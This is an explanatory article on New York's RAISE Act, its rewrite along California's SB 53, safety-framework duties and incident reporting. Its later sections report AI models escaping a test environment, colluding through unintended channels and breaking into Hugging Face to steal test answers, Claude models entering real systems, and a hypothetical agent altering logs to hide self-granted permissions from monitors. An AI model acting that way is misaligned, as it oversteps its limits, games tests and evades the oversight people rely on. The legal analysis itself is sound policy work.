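# New York's RAISE Act and state laws that require AI developers to follow their own safety protocols

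## How the law was passed, rewritten and aligned with California's

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York State law on catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. It requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan (a "frontier AI framework", or "framework") and to report serious incidents to the state. Two Democrats, Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) confirmed in November.

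The name "RAISE Act" refers to two quite different texts. The legislature passed the first (the June 2025 text) in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would replace it. She signed the replacement (the final text) on 27 March 2026. Most of it follows a California statute, SB 53.

Large AI companies had voluntarily promised to write safety frameworks before either state passed its law. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) gave as a reason for legislating that no law held the companies to this promise, so a company could still cut corners for profit. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a broader bill to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then convened a working group, which reported in June 2025, and State Senator Scott Wiener wrote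 SB 53 to carry out its recommendations.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the concessions Wiener had to make. The bill dropped independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, while New York's bill was still waiting for Hochul's decision. All of these concessions later influenced New York's law. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier-AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

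### Whom and what the law covers

The final text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

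Only large frontier developers need a framework. Other frontier developers must publish a short description of each new model, report incidents, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law doesn't cover businesses that only use someone else's model or build a product on it, as the law firm DWT points out in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

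The danger that all this paperwork addresses is "catastrophic risk", and the definition is narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The model must also be doing one of three things:

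- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

So a model that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would not pose a catastrophic risk under this definition, no matter how many of them it hurt. The definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form from sources other than such models, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving a model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

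Accredited New York colleges and universities are exempt to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, and so is Empire AI, a research consortium with state funding. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State, a condition that any widely sold model will meet.

### From introduction to passage

Bores told the newsletter Transformer, for *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, that the top AI companies had seen two drafts before the bill was introduced. Some engaged substantively with the drafts, while others chose not to comment.

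The version introduced in the legislature in March 2025 was by far the toughest. That version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the auditor's report. It barred retaliation against employees who warned of danger. Fines could reach 5% of the developer's spending on computing to train its frontier models, and 15% for repeat violations.

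The March bill's employee protections, percentage fines and audit requirement were gone when both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025. Bores explained the loss of the employee protections by arguing that New York's Labor Law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) by the policy-tracking firm MultiState. Flat caps of $10 million and $30 million replaced the percentage fines. These caps were lower for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on training, since 5 percent of $200 million is $10 million. Some summaries still list an annual independent audit among the law's duties, but that requirement comes from the March bill and is in neither the June 2025 text nor the final text.

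The June 2025 text, a later printing of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), still barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". California's law never had such a ban. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing crimes with no meaningful human intervention. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, apart from training, testing and legal compliance, so a developer could not have avoided the ban by keeping a dangerous model in-house. The attorney general could have sought an injunction as well as a fine.

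### The governor's rewrite

The campaign for a veto began within the week. On 17 June, Hedger (2025) wrote to Hochul on behalf of the trade association NetChoice, arguing in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* that the bill would add to a harmful patchwork of state rules and wrongly place liability on developers. Hochul had until the end of the year to act, which left months for lobbying. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their state lobbying money on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 during 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose funders included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran advertisements against Bores, by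 then a candidate for Congress.

On 9 December Hochul sent the legislature a counter-proposal that replaced the entire June 2025 text with SB 53, nearly word for word. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* first reported the proposal, citing two people who had read it, and City & State (2025) obtained the draft and confirmed the report. One of Lapowsky's sources summed up the message to the sponsors as "Take it or leave it." The draft removed the deployment ban, capped fines at $1 million and gave companies 15 days to report an incident.

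Critics attributed the rewrite to political donations. Dayen, in *The American Prospect*, pointed to recent fundraisers for Hochul by the investor Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, and by the industry association Tech:NYC. Their timing is suggestive but does not establish a motive, and Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on government decisions. The bill's supporters also raised about $250,000 for Hochul, at an event that Bores co-hosted. According to Lapowsky's sources, however, Tech:NYC had preferred some of the June wording to California's, and the governor's draft went beyond what the association was pushing for.

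Hochul's stated reason for the rewrite was vagueness. In the memorandum accompanying her signature, quoted by DWT, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The objection had some merit. The June 2025 text relied heavily on the words "reasonable", "appropriate" and "unreasonable", and a developer could not have known in advance how much risk was too much. Courts routinely apply such standards in negligence cases, however, so vagueness alone need not have been fatal. The final text is more specific about what developers must document, but it removes the safety standard and still does not define how much risk is too much. It lists ten subjects that a framework must cover and leaves each developer to decide what is safe enough. The list comes from SB 53, which the California committee described as prescribing no particular standards.

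The sponsors won back some provisions before Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, a week after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists them. Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A framework would have to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each risk, whereas California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A new state office would oversee the law, with broader authority than its Californian counterpart. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Tech:NYC (2025) also welcomed the result, calling alignment with California a step toward reducing the patchwork of state laws. A month later, Gounardes acknowledged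 to the San Francisco Public Press (2026) that the governor's office had insisted on the Californian model and that the sponsors had failed to persuade it otherwise.

### The chapter amendment

A New York governor who wants to change a bill needs the legislature to do it. She can agree on changes with the legislature's leaders and the bill's sponsors, sign the bill as it stands, and rely on the legislature to pass a second bill making the changes in the next session. The second bill is called a chapter amendment because it amends an existing "chapter" of the state's laws. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes Hochul as an active user of chapter amendments. They often make only small changes, but the one for the RAISE Act replaced the whole law.

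Until the second bill passes, the statute on the books is the version the governor did not want, and the countdown to its effective date continues. The June 2025 text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which works out to 19 March 2026. This is why older summaries give a March 2026 effective date, and why Berman and Oberfield told readers to expect enforcement that spring.

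The amending bill reached the Assembly on 6 January 2026, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and the Senate version followed two days later. The Senate passed it on 28 January by 58 votes to 1, a count recorded in PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, and the Assembly passed it on 11 March. Gounardes's spokesperson had told the San Francisco Public Press that if the legislature had not finished by 19 March, "we are not doing our jobs correctly." The bill reached Hochul on 20 March and she signed it on 27 March, according to the timeline in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. By a count of days from 19 March, the June 2025 text, including its deployment ban, was in force in New York for eight days, until Hochul's signature moved the start date to 1 January 2027 with immediate effect.

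### What the rewrite took away and what it added

The table sets the two New York texts beside the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | June 2025 text | Final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for coverage | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost for the model; over $100 million spent in total on training frontier models; some distilled models included | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as the final text |
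| Harm threshold | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same as the final text |
| Ban on deployment at "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million per violation |
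| Enforcing body | Attorney General | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| Whistleblower protections | No | No | Yes |

The largest change was the removal of the ban, which in the June 2025 text would have let the state argue in court that a model was too dangerous to release. Under the final text, a large developer that follows its own framework and describes the risks honestly may release a model regardless of what its assessment found. The final text also removed the injunction, so the attorney general's main remedy is a fine, now a tenth of its earlier size. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

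The switch from computing cost to revenue exempts companies that spend heavily on training before they earn much, as many AI start-ups do. City & State noted that it also favors Chinese developers, whose revenues tend to be lower. The gap widened with a change to the rules on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it picks up similar abilities. The June 2025 text covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, a clause aimed at companies like China's DeepSeek. The final text drops that clause and covers a distilled model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. MultiState argues that both tests cover the most advanced developers anyway. That is probably true of the biggest American companies, but it doesn't address the concern about capable newcomers with little revenue.

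Some of the changes made the law stricter, and critics of the rewrite tend not to mention them. The casualty threshold is about half what it was. Evading control is now one of the ways a model can create a catastrophic risk, whereas the June 2025 text required a weapon or a crime. The list of crimes shrank, though, so an autonomous model that committed arson would have fit the old definition more easily than the new one. Frontier developers with little revenue now have some duties even if their training cost less than $100 million, which matters more as computing gets cheaper. The main civil penalties, however, apply only to large frontier developers. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

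The San Francisco Public Press concluded that the amended law and SB 53 are nearly indistinguishable in effect, and that companies now have to report only after people have died or been injured or a billion dollars has been lost. The claim about reporting is slightly overstated. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, but the fourth, a model deceiving its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, does not. More importantly, New York's new office has a power that California's law withholds from its regulator. It may write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting and publication requirements, so the state could tighten disclosure without new legislation. On its face, that power would not let the office bring back the ban.

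New York's law is weaker than California's in one respect, because it has no protections for whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer must not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a violation, and a large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. Most of the major developers are in California, where their staff already have these protections, but an engineer in a New York office may have to rely on the state's general Labor Law, which may not cover as much as Bores says.

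## The duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework

The law's core requirement is the safety framework. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) gives the text of section 1421 that will be in force on 1 January 2027. It requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website. These are separate duties. A developer that has published its framework still fails to implement it if it never sets up the tests it describes, and fails to comply with it if it runs the tests but ignores the results.

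### What a framework must cover

The company must describe in detail how it handles ten matters, four of which concern what it does with its models. It must define thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and explain how it tests for them. It must explain what mitigations follow from the test results, and how it reviews the results and mitigations before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also explain how it handles the risks of internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight.

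The other six matters concern the organization around the models:

- its use of outside assessors;
- security for the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run);
- its response to critical safety incidents;
- internal governance to make sure that staff carry out the plan;
- the criteria for updating the framework;
- its use of national and international standards and industry best practice.

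OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which predates these laws, gives an example of a threshold. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. At that level, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

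New York does not require a threshold at that or any other level. A company does not have to hire outside assessors, but it must describe how it handles their use.

### Updates, model reports and public statements

A company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", and it may change the framework at any other time. After a material change (the law does not define "material"), the company has thirty days to publish the new version and a justification. So a company could loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and publish both documents afterward. The law does not settle which version binds the company in the meantime. The state would presumably argue for the old version, since the duty is to comply with a framework that the company has published.

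Frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the day they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Smaller developers need only give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, say how far outside evaluators took part, and list the other steps they took under the framework. Most large developers already publish a "system card" with each model, which satisfies the duty if it contains this information.

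A company must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to outsiders. A model that it uses only internally needs no report, however capable it is, but the framework must still cover it.

The law also forbids every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. A company has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

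Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

Section 1427 of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Without such a clause, a state could punish a broken safety promise only under some other law, for instance by arguing that the promise had deceived customers.

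Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will not release any model scoring above 60% on a named cyberattack test until a monitor that blocks attack requests is running. A new model scores 70%, and the company releases it with the monitor unfinished. The attorney general would have to prove that the law covers the company and the model, that the promise was in the framework on release day, that the model had scored above 60%, and that the monitor was not running. Test logs and release records would be enough to prove nearly all of this. The attorney general would not have to prove that the model hurt anyone, that it was dangerous, or that the company meant to violate its framework. The good-faith defense would not help the company, because it protects statements and not conduct. The severity of the violation would affect only the size of the penalty.

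If the framework had instead promised "appropriate safeguards" for models with "significant" cyber capability, the company could reply that in its judgment 70% was not significant, or that its existing filters were appropriate. The attorney general would need expert witnesses to show otherwise, and the case would become an argument about what was reasonable. Hochul complained that the June 2025 text created roughly this kind of uncertainty, though here the company would have chosen the vague words itself.

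If the company had instead deleted the promise a week before the release, there would be nothing to breach. The company would have to publish a justification within thirty days, and it could not mislead anyone in it, but "our competitors release similar models without this safeguard" could be an honest justification. Section 1421 gives the state no power to reject a justification for being a bad one.

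### Self-regulation without the approval step

The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed something similar, which he called enforced self-regulation, in a 1982 article on corporate crime. He and the law professor Ian Ayres developed the idea in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Government rules tend to fit individual companies badly and to fall behind the technology, so under this model each company writes its own. The regulator approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak, and the state can punish the company for breaking approved rules.

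New York has the first and last of these steps but not the middle one, since nobody at the state approves a framework. A company does not have to send its framework to the state, though section 1429 allows the new state office to consider requiring that.

The omission matters because, without approval, a company can write rules that it could never break. The company with the strictest and most precise framework runs the greatest legal risk under section 1427, so its lawyers have a reason to change "we will" to "we may". The law could therefore make frameworks worse than they were when they were voluntary.

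Defenders of the approach respond that the law lists the subjects a framework must cover, so a company can't skip a difficult one. A company that drops a promise must publish the change and justify it, and the ban on misleading statements prevents it from advertising a strong framework while keeping a weak one. AEI adds that mandated transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

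The best answer to vague frameworks may be the requirement to describe things "in detail". Section 1427 also penalizes failure to publish a *compliant* document, so the attorney general could argue that a framework that relies on words like "appropriate" and "significant" does not comply. How much detail is enough will remain unclear until a court or the office decides. Even then, the argument works only against vagueness, because a company could describe a very low standard in detail and comply fully.

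The voluntary system was weak enough that the law could do it little harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), whose recommendations led to SB 53, called for more than disclosure. Its "trust but verify" approach paired industry expertise with robust, independent checks on companies' safety claims. New York does not require such checks before a model's release.

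### The first disputes in California

SB 53 imposes the same duty and allows penalties on the same ground. It took effect in January 2026, and the first public complaint came within six weeks.

OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was the first it released and treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity, the level below Critical. In the system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but was activating the associated safeguards anyway. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that some of these safeguards were missing. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at this level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that Midas saw no sign OpenAI had put them in place.

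OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him.

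Who was right depends on how to read a passage that OpenAI wrote and itself called ambiguous. To win a case, California would have had to show either that the passage required the safeguards regardless of the model's long-range autonomy or that the model had such autonomy. The second would have been hard to prove, because OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests. Midas pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, which suggests that the newer model had long-range autonomy but doesn't prove it. OpenAI also published its clarification of the passage on the day it released the model, which makes the clarification look a lot like an amendment written to fit the product.

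In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. They reportedly operated on their own for days, so the February defense would be hard to repeat for them. Several experts told Nolan that the models also seemed to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI did not say whether it agreed. Tyler Johnston, the founder of Midas, thought a plain reading put the models at that level but acknowledged that this was disputable. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and those the models exploited may not have been severe enough.

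Midas's next complaint, in September, was much easier to check. It concerned a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to meet its obligations under the new laws. The document committed OpenAI to assessing every new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assigning each a tier from one to three. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But according to Midas, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

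On these facts, OpenAI's position looks weak. If it never assigned the tiers, it broke its own framework, and if it assigned them privately, it still had to summarize the results in its transparency reports. OpenAI could win by showing that its published evaluations amount to the same assessments under other names, but none of them seems to match the assessment for loss of control.

If only the newer of the two documents counts as the legal framework, OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level, probably the strongest it has made, may not be enforceable. Nolan described the Preparedness Framework in July as a voluntary commitment, although Midas's February complaint had treated it as binding under SB 53. New York's definition may help. It covers any "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, so a company could not easily take a document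 outside the law by giving it a different title.

The question is current because OpenAI rated Astra as Critical and released it. The release was not necessarily a breach, because OpenAI promised to halt until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and OpenAI also writes that standard.

### What California did about it

In February the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. After the Hugging Face attack, it opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had asked the state to add rules to SB 53.

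On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint does allege, as a case under SB 53 might, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

The difference in remedies may explain why. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, whereas SB 53 provides for capped fines. New York's attorney general could seek similar remedies, because section 1424 preserves those available under other laws. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major lab has identified,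 and that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The GPT-5.3-Codex and risk-tier complaints came from an outside group comparing published documents, a method that catches only breaches visible in those documents. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California's complaint alleges that even with subpoenas, the state received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites testimony to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. A framework could truthfully promise "monitoring" of that kind without giving readers any way to judge how well it worked.

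### What Anthropic's risk reports show about outside checking

Anthropic's published risk reports on its models show how much depends on what a company notices and chooses to disclose. In its 186-page report of August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter, that it had not noticed earlier, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Outsiders could hardly have found either problem from a published framework.

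If a company had promised in its framework to keep the filter running, a gap like the one in the classifier would have put it in breach under New York's law for eleven months without its knowledge. The good-faith defense might well cover the company's public assurances during that time, but not the breach itself.

In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published two versions of its review of the section on AI-automated research in an earlier Anthropic report, from February. METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines that the second version anticipated, so it knew of changes that readers of the public report could not yet see.

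METR was assessing an argument about risk, not legal compliance, but a regulator who reads only what a company has published faces the same difficulty, because that account may be incomplete or outdated. New York's attorney general can investigate but first needs some reason to suspect a breach, and the law neither requires an auditor nor protects whistleblowers who could provide one.

### Illinois and the pending bills

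Illinois's law, SB 315, has the same basic structure as SB 53 and New York's law, with a published framework, risk assessment and mitigation, but it also requires third-party evaluation. CSIS notes that such provisions have been fragile, since New York and California both dropped theirs. Illinois also protects whistleblowers.

Compulsory evaluation requires someone outside the company to check on it, but this falls short of the approval step in Braithwaite's model because an evaluator can only report a low standard, not raise it. New York may benefit as well, because the same few companies sell the same models in every state, and an evaluation done for Illinois could give New York's attorney general a reason for suspicion, which public documents rarely do.

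Two other states had bills at earlier stages in June 2026. Michigan's HB 4668 would also require third-party evaluation, but it was not close to final approval, and CSIS warns that the requirement could be dropped, as it was in California. It would apply to companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on models over the previous twelve months, so it could cover developers whose revenue is too low for New York's heavier duties. Massachusetts's S 2630 is closer to New York's law, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and optional outside evaluation, though it does protect whistleblowers.

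## Incident reports, registration and penalties

New York does not check frameworks in advance, so it will depend heavily on what companies report after something has gone wrong. Companies send these reports to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

### What companies must report, and how fast

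Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident". The final text, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), lists four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized changes to or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
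- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A single injury is enough to require a report if it results from stolen model weights or a loss of control. Harm from a catastrophic risk presumably has to meet the threshold in that term's definition, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

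A company must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The second starting point keeps a company from extending the deadline by delaying its own conclusion. If engineers find convincing evidence on a Friday evening, the report is due on Monday evening, even if the lawyers are still debating how to classify the event. California allows 15 days, according to *New York's RAISE Act Signals a Push Toward State-Level AI Safety Standards*.

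The report can be short, but it must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. A company that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents. DIGIT must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

A shorter deadline applies in emergencies. If a critical safety incident is likely to kill or seriously injure someone very soon, the company has 24 hours from learning of the danger to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But this duty covers only critical safety incidents, and most of the definition of that term requires harm that has already happened. If a company learned that thieves were about to use its stolen model in an attack, this law might therefore not require it to warn anyone until the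 attack hurt somebody.

### Three cases under the old and new definitions

The June 2025 text of the New York State Senate's earlier bill defined a "safety incident" much more broadly. Besides actual critical harm, it covered four kinds of event that need not hurt anyone: a model autonomously doing something no user had requested; the theft, escape or accidental release of model weights, or unauthorized access to them; a critical failure of technical or administrative controls; and unauthorized use of a model. These events had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which excluded trivial faults. No court has interpreted either definition, so the results below are interpretations of the text.

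If hackers copied the weights of a powerful model and nobody had yet been harmed, the June 2025 text would very probably have required a report, since it listed theft of weights and a dangerous model in criminal hands is good evidence of increased risk. Under the final text, theft without injury is not by itself a critical safety incident. A catastrophic risk requires the model to do something, such as carry out a cyberattack or evade its developer's control. A person copying the weights does not meet that requirement, although the law counts intangible property and the weights may be worth more than $1 billion. The requirement might be met if a model copied its own weights to an outside server. The developer would have to report if the stolen model injured someone, but by then the model might be running on a criminal's computers, where the developer could not see what it was doing.

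Suppose an AI agent working inside the company alters its activity logs to hide from the monitoring system that it has given itself extra permissions. The final text requires the company to report this even if no harm follows, provided that the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception, so the company would still have to report the incident if it happened during a test of the agent's coding ability.

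The June 2025 text would probably have covered the altered logs too, either as behavior no user had requested or as a failure of controls. The state would not have had to show that the model used deception, but it would have had to connect the logs to a risk of critical harm, which meant harm through a weapon or a crime. The final text treats evading control as a route to catastrophe in itself, so it is about as strong as the June text in this case. Its weak point is the word "materially", because the developer is the first to judge whether an incident meets that standard, and an agent that only hid a shortcut in a coding task probably would not meet it.

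The third case is real and comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which examined four incidents where its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

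These incidents would probably not be reportable under the final text. Nobody stole weights, there were no known injuries, the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, and a model that recklessly ignores evidence has not deceived its developer. Under the June 2025 text, the case for reporting would have been strong, because the testers had asked for attacks on simulated targets and the barrier between the test and the internet had failed. Anthropic could have replied that a configuration error is a human mistake and is little evidence about the risk of critical harm. But a model breaking into a real company without anyone intending it is a smaller version of the conduct described in the definition of critical harm.

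In a similar case, California concluded that OpenAI's Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it. SB 53 lists the same four kinds of incident as New York's law, and the two laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

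The hack came closer to the deception category than the Claude incidents did. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but they found an unintended way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet (Narayan 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). That looks like subverting controls, and OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, not their honesty. It is less clear whether the agents used "deceptive techniques." DIGIT does not have to follow California's reading, but a company that decided not to report a similar event could cite that reading.

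No company or official appears to have disclosed a report filed under SB 53, but some may have been filed, since California keeps the reports confidential too. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that one of California's remaining tasks is to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York gets reports sooner than California does, but they cover the same small set of events.

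### Internal models and confidential reports

Large frontier developers must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the office accepts another reasonable schedule proposed by the company. This duty partly makes up for the narrow definition of an incident. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face hack were instances of an unreleased research model, which needed no public transparency report. In New York, a company that assessed the risk from such a model after an escape would have to include that assessment in its next summary, even if the escape was not reportable.

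The duty covers only assessments that a company has made, although a company that made none would probably be breaking its framework, which must describe how it assesses these risks. The law does not specify how long or detailed a summary must be.

The public will not see incident reports or these summaries, because the law exempts both from New York's Freedom of Information Law, under which people can request government records. (The exemption for summaries refers to section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting slip, but someone requesting the records might try to use it.) From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about incidents, along with any recommended changes to the law. The law does not expressly require DIGIT to publish this report. So few companies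 build frontier models that DIGIT may have to leave out most of the detail to keep them anonymous.

Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) draws attention to this secrecy. The secrecy is awkward because the legislature's own findings state that public trust would benefit from access to information about frontier AI. If a model injured someone, its other users might learn of the injury only from the press or a lawsuit.

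There are good security reasons for keeping a new report confidential. It may describe a flaw that the company has not yet fixed, or explain how a model got past its monitors, which would help others repeat the attack. Companies may also write more candidly if competitors cannot read their reports. These reasons weaken once the company has fixed the flaw, but the exemption has no end date. DIGIT could require companies to publish an account of an incident after a delay, because the exemption covers the reports the office receives and section 1429 lets it consider new publication requirements.

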